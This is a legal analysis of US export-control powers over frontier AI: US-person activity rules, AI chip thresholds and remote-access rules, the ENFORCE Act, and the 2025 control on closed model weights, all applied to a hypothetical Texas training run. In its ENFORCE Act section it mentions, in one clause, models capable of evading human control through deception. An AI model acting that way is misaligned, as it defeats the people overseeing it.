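BIS applies these provisions through section 744.6 of the EAR, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*. US persons need a license to support chemical or biological weapons anywhere, nuclear explosive devices or missiles in many countries, or the military intelligence services of China, Russia and several other countries. Support includes moving foreign goods between foreign countries and "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" one of the forbidden activities. An American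 who repairs a European machine at a missile factory in one of the listed countries therefore needs a license, even if the machine has no connection with the United States. The restriction on weapons work is old, but as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Don't Forget Expansion Under US Export Controls of Restrictions on US Persons* explains, BIS spelled out what counts as support only in March 2021.

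The term "US person" is unusually broad here. It covers citizens, green card holders, refugees and asylees wherever they are, and American companies with their foreign branches. In its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), BIS confirmed that it also covers "any person in the United States". The limits on what work US persons may do therefore apply to an engineer on a work visa in Texas, even though the rules on access to controlled source code treat the same engineer as a foreign person.

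### From chip factories to nuclear weapons

On October 7, 2022, BIS released a rule restricting exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those restrictions covered only items subject to the EAR, so an American could still have helped a Chinese factory with foreign equipment outside the regulations. BIS closed that gap by using section 744.6 to require US persons to get a license before shipping such equipment to an advanced Chinese chip factory, facilitating the shipment, or servicing the equipment once it was there. The rule defined "advanced" by the chips a factory made, such as flash memory with 128 or more layers.

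ECRA's list of subjects does not include chip factories, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to connect them to a subject on the list. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS reasoned that chipmaking equipment produces advanced chips, which supply the computing power needed to model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and defense industries, makes it hard for an American supplier to know which chips will serve which purpose. BIS therefore required a license even if the supplier could not tell what the chips were for.

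To do this, BIS used its power to inform US persons that an activity "could involve" support for a listed weapon. BIS can send that notice to a single company by letter, but here it notified every US person through the Federal Register. The license requirement took effect on October 12, a day before the Federal Register printed the rule. BIS would deny applications by default, except those for factories in China owned by American or allied companies, which it would review case by case. It expected the main provision to produce only five more license applications a year.

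### The departures

That estimate was a poor guide to how many people would be affected. In the first week, three American makers of chipmaking equipment, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, began or prepared to pull employees out of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading memory chip maker, according to Transport Topics' *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory*. Their engineers had been fine-tuning the machines inside the factory. BIS had also just put YMTC on its unverified list, which restricts purchases of American technology, so it was unclear which measure had prompted the withdrawals.

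The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, told its American employees, including green card holders, to stop serving customers in China directly or indirectly until further notice. ASML gave this instruction while it was still working out which factories the rule covered, according to a company memo quoted by Pan, Cao and Qu in *Tech war*.

Naura, China's top maker of chipmaking equipment, also told its American employees in China to stop helping develop components and machinery, according to TelecomLead's *China's YMTC asks US employees to leave due to chip export restrictions*. By October 24, YMTC had asked Americans in core technical positions to leave, and several had already gone. YMTC's chief executive, Simon Yang, who held a US passport, had stepped down before BIS announced the rule. TechSpot's *Chinese chipmaker YMTC is asking American employees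 to leave the company* reports a suspicion that he did so because of the coming restrictions.

The available figures give only a rough idea of how many people the rule affected:

- KLA and Lam withdrew dozens of technical support staff from YMTC, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*.
- The same newspaper found 43 Americans in senior executive positions at 16 Chinese chip companies, as Jeong relates in *What about US export controls*. This is a count of people at risk, and not of people who left.
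- Hundreds of Chinese-American executives might have to choose between their citizenship and their jobs, Gordon (2022) wrote in *Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms*.
- Reporters could not establish how many citizens and green card holders YMTC would force out, according to Malay Mail's *China's YMTC asks core US employees to leave* (2022).

Some of the people who stopped work may not have needed to. On October 28, BIS explained that the new requirement applied to people who authorized a shipment, delivered the equipment or serviced it. It did not apply to clerical staff who arranged transport or prepared financial documents, or to development work with no direct link to supplying or servicing an advanced factory. The law firm ArentFox Schiff complained in *Just the Facts* that this guidance would have been useful three weeks earlier, and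 doubted that the rule had required all the departures. BIS had also given some multinational companies permission to continue operating in China.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged that companies might be doing more than the rules required. A commenter had warned that a supplier unable to identify a factory would abandon the sale. In *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), BIS shared this concern about the companion control on shipments and predicted that guidance would reduce the problem both there and under section 744.6.

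The revised regulation is narrower in some respects. It exempts individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, unless owners from China or another restricted country hold a majority stake. It also does not cover assembly, testing and packaging that do not change a chip's level of technology. But BIS extended the restriction beyond China to Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.

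### A training run in Texas

The words "wherever located" cover Texas as well as China. This makes the power over US persons potentially much stronger than the deemed export rules, which a lab can satisfy by giving sensitive work to citizens and green card holders. If BIS could lawfully treat a training run as support for a listed subject, the lab could not avoid the rules by reassigning the work, because everyone in the United States is a US person. Moving the run abroad would not help, since the rules would still bind the company and its American employees there.

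BIS's Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration could notify the lab, at first orally, that its work could involve support for a listed weapon or a foreign military intelligence service. The official would not have to prove that any weapon existed. Because ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from ordinary judicial review, the lab's best argument would be that Congress never gave BIS power over this kind of work.

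The government has its best case with biological weapons. Section 744.6 covers them in every country, and ECRA covers activities that "may support" their design or production. BIS could argue that a model able to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus fits that description. It could add that its 2022 reasoning relied on a longer chain of events, from machine to chip to computer to simulated warhead. The license requirement applied then even if nobody at an equipment maker knew of a weapon.

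In 2022, BIS identified a foreign beneficiary. It pointed to the Chinese government's policy of sharing civilian technology with the military, and to Chinese organizations it already restricted, some of which ran supercomputers that BIS believed were used in nuclear weapons work. But a general-purpose model in Texas has no particular weapon maker as its intended user. The lab could argue that "relating to specific" weapons requires a connection with an identifiable weapon or program. The government could answer that "specific" merely introduces the list that follows it. But if possible misuse by an unknown person were enough, BIS could also require a license to manufacture ordinary laboratory equipment in Ohio, and the list would hardly limit its power.

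The argument also has a timing problem. ECRA refers to the development of a weapon, but training develops a model, which helps a weapon maker only if that person gains access to it through the lab's service, a public release or theft. An order barring the lab from serving suspicious users would fit the danger more closely than an order against training. The government might reply that it cannot rely on the lab to prevent theft once the weights exist. That is a serious reason to want power over training, but it does not show that Congress granted that power.

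The weapons provisions are better suited to forbidding a training run than to supervising one. If BIS found that a run would make a material contribution to biological weapons, the statute would require it to deny a license. BIS could approve the run on condition that the lab add safeguards only if it concluded that, with them, the contribution would no longer be material.

Foreign intelligence services are a weaker basis for an order. If a Chinese military intelligence agency commissioned a model, BIS could stop Americans from training it. BIS could stop work on a commercial model with customers around the world only if the lab knew that its work might assist such an agency, although being aware of a high probability can count as knowing. Even then, the lab could block the agency's accounts and continue training.

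BIS has not used all the authority that Congress gave it over foreign services. In July 2024 it proposed, in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), to extend section 744.6 to more military and intelligence organizations and to military production. As of August 2026, the section still covered only military intelligence. A broader rule would cover more foreign customers, but BIS would still need to connect the training run to one of them.

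A legally doubtful letter might still cause a pause. ASML stopped its American staff from serving Chinese customers before it knew which factories the rule covered, and a lab's lawyers might advise it to stop a training run while they studied the letter. This pause would probably be harder to sustain than ASML's. Equipment makers could keep selling to customers outside China, but a frontier lab that cannot train its next model risks losing its whole business, so it would have a strong reason to go to court quickly.

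### The ENFORCE Act

In May 2024 two Republican and two Democratic members of the House introduced a bill that would have added AI to the list. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *ENFORCE Act* (2024) would have let the President control US persons' activities relating to "covered artificial intelligence systems", and let BIS require a license for activities that might support the "design, development, production, use" or maintenance of such a system. Training a model is part of developing it, so this wording would have applied to a training run in Texas without any argument about weapons or foreign services.

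The interim definition of a covered system included models with capabilities that pose a serious risk to national security. The bill gave three examples: making it substantially easier to build or use weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A system also qualified if people could reasonably expect it to have such capabilities, so the law could have covered a model before its training was complete. The Commerce Department would have had a year to write a lasting definition. The bill did not extend to AI systems the rule that material contributions must be refused, so BIS could have approved a training run with conditions.

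The sponsors presented the bill as a way to keep American AI from China. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, its Republican chairman, Michael McCaul, told members that BIS "lacks the clear legal authority to control the export of AI systems". McCaul also wanted BIS to be able to restrict American labs' work with the Chinese Communist Party, and said the bill would not affect open-source models. A committee summary gave the example of requiring leading US labs to carry out security checks before collaborating with labs linked to the Chinese military. In *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Monumental Bill Giving Admin Authority to Export Control*, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic sponsor, warned of future cyberattacks on the United States. The sponsors did not present the bill as a way to halt training at home, although its wording would have allowed BIS to try.

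The committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 3 on May 22, 2024, the last action listed in LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024). The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and it appears to have had no direct successor. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025 to stop US developers from advancing AI capabilities in China. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. That bill concerns the use of controlled items over a network, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

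A lab fighting a BIS order would cite the ENFORCE Act as evidence that lawmakers considered the existing power too narrow. In its summary, the committee warned that American researchers could work in Chinese labs on AI capable of producing bioweapons, "with no way for BIS to respond". If the committee thought BIS lacked authority over even that work, it is unlikely to have believed that BIS could stop an ordinary training run in Texas.

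But the summary overstated the gap. Section 744.6 already prohibited Americans from taking a job they knew might contribute to a biological weapon anywhere in the world. Eight months after the committee's vote, BIS also added the weights of the largest closed models to its export control list without waiting for a new statute.

Law firms described the bill as at least partly clarifying existing powers. Snell & Wilmer's *The ENFORCE Act* says it would "clarify" BIS's authority to restrict exports of AI systems and related activities of US persons. Fenwick's *Bipartisan Group Introduces Legislation to Control Exports of AI Systems* notes that the agency already had authority over emerging technologies and expects the bill to "expand and clarify" its powers. The government could therefore argue in court that the sponsors mainly wanted to remove doubt. It could also argue that one committee is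 not Congress, and that a bill can die because members oppose it, think it unnecessary or run out of time. The lab would have a stronger argument in the list that Congress did enact, which names weapons and foreign services but not AI.

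## Controls on AI chips

BIS could use its power over US persons to stop a training run only if it connected the run to a listed weapon or a foreign intelligence service. It can control advanced AI chips without such a connection because they are already on the Commerce Control List. Frontier labs keep buying these chips in large numbers, and factories in Taiwan make most of them, so the government might try to stop training in the United States by cutting off the supply.

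### How BIS measures a chip

ECCN 3A090 covers the chips, and 4A090 covers computers and components that contain them. Some AI servers fall under encryption entries instead because they encrypt data. BIS added ".z" paragraphs to those entries so that these servers face the same controls as the chips.

BIS rates a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP). AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, an operation called a multiply-accumulate. The formula is:

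TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. The rate is doubled because each multiply-accumulate is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so BIS multiplies by the length to make the rates comparable. It uses the number format that gives the highest score. Nvidia's H100, for example, can perform about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,800.

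Since October 2023, the stricter part of 3A090 has covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a manufacturer could divide one powerful chip into several small ones that each fell below the limit.

The foreign direct product rule that covers AI chips made in Taiwan uses the same specifications. Engineers design nearly all leading chips with American software, and the factories use American machines, so the rule covers almost the whole market.

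### From October 2022 to the H20 letter

The first chip controls, in October 2022, combined a limit on processing power with a limit on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 with a slower connection, which it could sell to China without a license. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concludes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put too much weight on connection speed and underestimated what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. In October 2023, BIS replaced the connection test with a test of performance density, which is processing power relative to chip area.

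BIS expanded the controls twice more before the Biden administration ended. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created further foreign direct product rules and restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the license requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule.

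By then BIS had also used an is-informed letter against Nvidia. The company had designed the H20 for China with a TPP of 2,368, low enough to stay outside the limits. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to send the H20, or any chip with similar memory or connection speeds, to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Five days later the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia reported a charge of $4.5 billion that quarter for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and said it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s. It expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter.

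The government soon reversed course and began granting licenses for the H20 in the summer of 2025. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to review case by case any exports to China of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These chips include the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's TPP.

The H20 letter cost Nvidia billions of dollars without reducing the supply of chips to American labs. If anything, a company that loses a foreign market has more factory capacity for its customers at home.

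### The rule of November 2026

By 2026 a Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could still rent them in another country. BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not itself subject to the EAR, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The interim final rule mostly keeps that position. BIS instead requires a license to ship the chips if the exporter knows how the data center will use them.

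The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added this end-use control to the EAR as section 744.24. It covers data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS reviews license applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

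"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP ratings of all the chips involved. The table shows how many Nvidia chips it takes to reach that threshold.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | About 5,070 |
| A100 | 4,992 | About 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 330 |

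This threshold is low by the standards of frontier training. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, a total that only the largest training runs had reached by early 2025. BIS wanted to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and running a model takes far fewer chips.

Morrison Foerster describes several provisions that make the control harder to avoid:

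- An operator must add together data centers that share workloads and data as a unified whole, so it cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a Chinese customer's chips between two buildings.
- The usual allowance for foreign goods with a small share of US content does not apply.
- A foreign operator that already has the chips needs a license before it starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, even if it had no part in the original export. BIS treats the new use as a reexport or in-country transfer.

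Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". According to Morrison Foerster, some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these existing arrangements are contestable.

BIS added the license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a high risk that buyers there will pass chips on. The exclusion for customers headquartered in the United States depends on reports to BIS, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide license requirement for chips and its control on model weights.

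The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its announcement of the rule that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations remarked, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS", according to Stan. A White House that wanted to use export law against a lab might therefore not have to wait for BIS to design the measure.

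Suppliers reacted within weeks. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. The paper estimates that the affected trade was worth at least $11 billion in 2026. The suppliers can sell many of these servers to American customers instead, so a lab in Texas may at first have more servers available to buy.

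### Chips in a Texas data center

Section 744.24 does not require a license to ship a finished server from Taiwan to Texas or to sell it there. The section applies to data centers "wherever located", but an exporter needs a license only for a regulated act, and neither the shipment nor the sale is one.

Even Chinese companies benefit from this limit. Nanos and colleagues point out that these companies may still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, could close that gap. It would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote use of items subject to the EAR, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bill is not meant to cover an American lab's use of its own chips.

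The government might try to cover imports. Some of BIS's foreign direct product provisions, including those on Huawei, also restrict an "export from abroad", which in its ordinary sense includes a shipment from Taiwan to Texas. But a lab would argue that ECRA does not let BIS regulate imports.

BIS has even less power over chips that are already installed. In June 2026, when it tightened its position on Chinese-owned companies abroad, it let legitimate data center operators keep using and servicing their chips until further notice, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). In November it gave operators with Chinese customers 90 days to get a license and threatened their future supplies. It did not order anyone to switch off a chip either time.

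One provision of the EAR does restrict the use of installed chips, even inside the United States. General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to use, store or service an item subject to the EAR if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it. BIS invoked it in May 2025, when it warned that companies using Huawei's Ascend chips might break the law because the chips had probably been made in violation of US controls. A lab could not lawfully run chips in Texas if it knew they had been smuggled between two foreign countries on the way there. Chips that arrived legally do not raise this problem, and a new license requirement would not turn past shipments into violations.

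### Designs sent abroad for manufacture

Most of the people who design the chips in a Texas data center work in the United States. Nvidia, Google and Amazon all design AI chips there and have them made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Sending a design file to Taiwan is clearly an export of technology, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could require a license for it.

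Taiwan is not among the countries for which this technology currently needs a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could change that within days by amending the regulations or sending letters to a few designers. BIS already regulates the relationship between designers and factories. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a factory to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data center chip unless it has specified grounds to conclude otherwise. The November 2026 rule narrows those grounds for designers with locations or parent companies in certain countries. The purpose is to stop Chinese companies, not American designers, from having powerful chips made abroad.

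A ban on sending designs would affect future chips more than current ones. TSMC already has the designs for the chips it is making and the masks, the patterned plates used to print those designs onto silicon. It could keep making those chips for American customers unless it needed more technical help from the designer. Nvidia introduces a new generation of chips about once a year, so the ban might not affect a lab until the next generation was due, and the lab could then buy more of the old one.

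A designer could also have its chips made at TSMC's factory in Arizona. Sending a design from California to Arizona is not an export, although showing it to a Taiwanese engineer there would be a deemed export. The factory began making silicon wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, but the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. That shipment is an export, and BIS could stop it. Amkor, a packaging company, is building a plant in Arizona, which in 2025 it expected to open in early 2028. As more of the work moves to the United States, BIS will have fewer shipments to control.

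### Parts that move between foreign countries

BIS would have more effect on current production if it controlled the movement of parts. Memory from South Korea goes to Taiwan, where TSMC joins it to the processor. Many finished chips then go to Mexico for assembly into servers. If the parts are subject to the EAR, each of these shipments is a reexport. A change of end user or end use within Taiwan is an in-country transfer, although it is less clear whether a packaging company that receives a chip becomes its end user.

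BIS requires no license for most of these shipments today. Where it does require one, an exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing lets many companies outside China receive chips for development, production or storage (Faegre Drinker 2025). BIS kept this exception when it rescinded the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule (Morrison Foerster). BIS could withdraw the exception and extend the license requirements to Taiwan and Mexico.

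Section 744.24 provides a model for a narrower measure. Read literally, it already requires a license to send chips from Taiwan to Mexico if the exporter knows that they will end up in a Texas data center with large Chinese customers. BIS may not have intended this, since its summary of the rule refers to overseas data centers. But it could write a similar control for chips destined for any data center that will train models above a certain size. Nvidia would then need a license to send an American frontier lab's chips through Mexico to Texas.

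The suppliers could respond by doing all the later work in Taiwan and shipping the servers straight to Texas, but they would still need memory from South Korea. The lab could also buy or rent chips from an American cloud company that had imported them for other customers, because BIS does not regulate that transaction. To prevent this, BIS would have to restrict chips for American cloud companies in general, which would greatly harm businesses that have nothing to do with frontier training.

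Either indirect route would also invite a legal challenge. According to ECRA's statement of policy, the government should use export controls only as far as necessary to restrict items that would strengthen another country's military to the detriment of US security, or to further US foreign policy and international obligations. A lab could argue that a control on shipments from Taiwan to Mexico serves neither purpose if it is meant to keep chips out of Texas. The government would have a stronger defense if the United States had agreed with other countries to limit frontier training, because the control would then help fulfill an international obligation. Both routes are still legally stronger than redefining a training run as an export, because they regulate acts that ECRA plainly covers.

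### How soon a shortage would matter

If BIS stopped all new AI chips from reaching the United States, labs would still receive those already in the country or on their way. That supply might last a few months. After that, each lab would be limited to the chips it had.

These chips would wear out slowly. Meta reported that when it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the run about 220 times in 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost only about 9 percent of those chips in a year at that rate.

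The shortage would matter sooner to a lab that wanted to train larger models. Let *k* be the lab's total computing power divided by the amount it uses for its largest training run, and let *g* be the factor by which it wants to enlarge that run each year. The lab has enough chips for *t* years, where:

*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth (*g* = 4), a lab that uses half its computing power for its largest run would need all of it after 6 months. A lab that uses a quarter would do so after 12 months, and one that uses a tenth after about 20. Supplies in transit would add a few months, so the cut would take roughly nine months to two years to limit training. A ban on sending new designs abroad would take longer, and might never limit training if TSMC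 kept making the older chips.

This is a rough calculation. A lab also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers, so it could reach the limit earlier if it didn't cut back on either. It could reach the limit later if it used more efficient training methods, increased the size of its training runs more slowly, or ran the same chips for longer.

Without new chips, a lab could no longer make its training runs larger, but it could keep training models of the size it had already reached. A cut in supply would therefore slow frontier development in the United States but not halt it in practice, and it would not affect a run already in progress.

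### American labs' data centers abroad

BIS has much more control over chips that American labs use in other countries, but license requirements vary by country. An advanced chip bound for the United Arab Emirates needs a license even if an American lab will use it. One bound for Malaysia does not if the customer is headquartered in the United States and the reporting requirements are met, but a lab that rents from a Malaysian operator might not qualify. Norway and the United Kingdom have no general license requirement now that BIS has rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, though BIS could impose one by rule or by letter.

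Labs do not generally publish how much of their computing power is abroad, but OpenAI has announced some of its plans. In September 2025 it put the planned US capacity of Stargate, its main data center program, at nearly 7 gigawatts. It had also announced a 1-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, in the UAE, which would be about an eighth of the combined total. These plans cover only part of OpenAI's computing, and other labs' shares abroad could be quite different. Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about three-quarters of the AI computing capacity in their worldwide dataset.

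The Abu Dhabi site, for example, depends on export licenses from BIS. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to G42, the Emirati company building the site. If BIS refused further licenses, the site could not grow as planned. A lab would probably respond by serving more foreign customers from the United States, which would leave fewer American chips for training. BIS could also grant a license for an overseas site in exchange for a promise about training in the United States, much as Commerce did with key recovery.

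BIS could try to regulate new uses of chips that a lab already has abroad. In the November 2026 rule, it treated an operator's decision to start serving Chinese customers as a transfer that needs a license, although the chips stayed in the same building. If BIS added frontier training to the restricted end uses, an American lab might need a license to switch its chips in Abu Dhabi from serving customers to training a model, though the same switch in Texas would not count as a transfer.

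## The 2025 control on closed model weights

The chip controls limit how much computing power a lab can obtain. In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration also tried to control the models that labs train with that power. As part of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS created ECCN 4E091, which covers the weights of the largest closed models (those whose weights are kept private). The entry took effect on January 13, 2025, and exporters had until May 15 to comply. Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The entry is still the most detailed control BIS has written for frontier models, and officials who wanted a new one would probably start from its text.

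### The threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied 4E091 to the "parameters" of any closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Parameters meant any values the model learned during training. BIS used the number of operations as a stand-in for capability because, for a given architecture, models trained with more computation generally perform better. It chose 10^26 because companies already stored models below that threshold around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make it significantly easier to threaten national security.

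A large cluster can reach the threshold in about a month. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, which is roughly the peak 16-bit speed of an H100. If the training run achieves 40 percent of that peak:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The weights therefore became a controlled item partway through a long run. 4E091 would not have covered a copy saved on day 20, after about 7 × 10^25 operations, but would have covered one saved on day 30. Until the weights became controlled, a lab that split the run between Texas and a foreign data center could have sent them back and forth without regard to the new entry.

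BIS included a worked example of how to count training operations. In a simple model with *N* parameters, each piece of training data takes 2*N* operations to produce an output and another 4*N* to work out how the parameters should change. Training on *D* pieces therefore takes 6*ND* operations. By this formula, a model with a trillion parameters would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion pieces of data, which in a language model are tokens (words or parts of words).

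Later training, such as fine-tuning, counted toward the total, but collecting the data did not. BIS anticipated that a lab might use a large closed model to write training data for a smaller one, a method that can transfer much of the large model's ability with little compute. If more than a tenth of the smaller model's training used unpublished data from one such source, the lab had to add the operations used to generate the data and train the large model to the smaller model's total, so a model trained with only 10^25 operations could exceed the threshold.

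### The exclusion of open-weight models

BIS did not control published weights. It reasoned that small companies and independent researchers used open-weight models for valuable work, including safety research, and that these benefits outweighed the risks for the time being. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The open-weight models also determined which closed models needed a license. BIS excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced open-weight model using the best published methods. If matching it took 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes this as letting the threshold "float upwards". BIS specified that the threshold should not fall when training methods improved.

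A company could also train a published model further. The new weights stayed outside 4E091 unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the floating threshold, whichever was higher. In the same example, the company could add up to 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

BIS thought a thief would have no reason to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. But the exclusion made the control depend on what developers anywhere in the world chose to publish. If a Chinese company published a model as good as the best American ones, BIS would have had to stop controlling those American models. A control designed this way cannot cover a lab's newest model for long if open-weight developers keep up.

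### Who could receive the weights

BIS required a license to send controlled weights to any country, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. These companies could receive weights without a license anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, if they stored the weights securely. If an applicant or its parent company was headquartered elsewhere, BIS would presume that it should deny the license.

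BIS was less clear about how it would treat license applications for the 18 favored countries. In one passage of its explanation, it said it would presume denial for every application, and in another it said it would presume approval for those countries. The regulation contained only the presumption of denial for companies based outside those countries.

The security conditions, which exporters had until January 15, 2026 to meet, appear in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws. They included:

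- **Buildings:** The data center needed an annual outside audit against the federal government's security standards for its most sensitive unclassified systems. It could have no windows in the server area, and it needed either constant guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.
- **Computers:** The operator had to keep the weights on devices that no other organization used and limit how fast information could leave through every connection.
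- **People:** The operator had to vet staff with access and run a program to detect insider threats. It was supposed to exclude anyone who had worked for the government or military of an arms-embargoed country.

The operator had to take particular care with any connection fast enough to leak the weights within six months, and could offer access over it only through a narrow, reviewed interface. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which a thief could copy in six months at about 63 kilobytes per second, slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

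BIS wrote demanding security standards for frontier models and applied them to American labs' copies abroad. A lab that kept its weights in the United States did not need the exception, so it did not have to meet these standards and could store the weights with much weaker protection.

### Foreign employees and the lab in Texas

BIS also exempted foreign staff who were "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 other places. Under the EAR, the term covers people employed for at least a year and some full-time contractors. Without the exemption, giving controlled weights to an engineer on a work visa would have been a deemed export subject to the worldwide license requirement.

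The exemption depended on the employer, so even a Chinese citizen at an American lab could qualify. It did not extend to a separate anti-terrorism control on the same entry, which covered Iran, Syria and North Korea, so an Iranian engineer on a work visa may still have needed a license.

The table applies the rule to the hypothetical lab in Texas, assuming that it has trained a model above the threshold.

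| What the lab does | License required by the rule? |
|---|---|
| Trains the model in Texas | No |
| Stores the weights in Texas or moves them to Ohio | No |
| Gives a permanent employee on a work visa access to the weights | No, with a possible exception for citizens of Iran, Syria and North Korea |
| Gives the weights to a visiting researcher employed by an Indian university | Yes |
| Copies the weights to its own data center in Ireland or Malaysia | No, if the site meets the security conditions |
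| Sends the weights to an Indian company | Yes, and BIS would presume denial |
| Serves foreign customers over a network | No new requirement |
| Publishes the weights | No |

The lab could train the model, improve it with its existing staff and sell access to it worldwide without applying for a license. BIS did not intend to hinder this work. It wrote that American developers might need large clusters and copies of their models abroad to keep their lead and serve foreign customers well.

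### Weights trained in other countries

BIS created a new foreign direct product rule that prevented labs from avoiding the control by training their models abroad. The rule treated weights as the product of the data center where they were trained. If someone outside the United States trained a model above the threshold on AI chips subject to the EAR, the weights also became subject to the EAR. This gave BIS jurisdiction over almost every large closed model, including those that foreign companies made without American staff or code.

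A French company could still have trained such a model in France and kept it there without asking BIS, but it would have needed a license or an exception to send the weights to another country.

BIS linked its jurisdiction over weights to the chips that produced them, but it still regulated only what happened to the weights after training.

### The warning to cloud providers

The part of the rule with the most domestic reach was a warning to cloud companies, which rent out computing power. BIS publishes a list of "red flags", signs that a transaction may lead to a violation. It added one for any provider that helped train a model for a customer, if the model was above the threshold and the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the United States and the 18 favored places.

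Suppose the American subsidiary of an Emirati company rents a cluster in Texas and trains a model covered by the control. The subsidiary is organized under US law, so it is not a foreign person, and handing it the finished weights in Texas is not an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) nevertheless saw a substantial risk that the subsidiary would send the weights to its parent. BIS warned that if the subsidiary did so without a license, the cloud provider would have aided and abetted the violation. The provider was supposed to ask whether the subsidiary planned to export the model and, if so, either apply for the required license or tell the subsidiary to apply before exporting.

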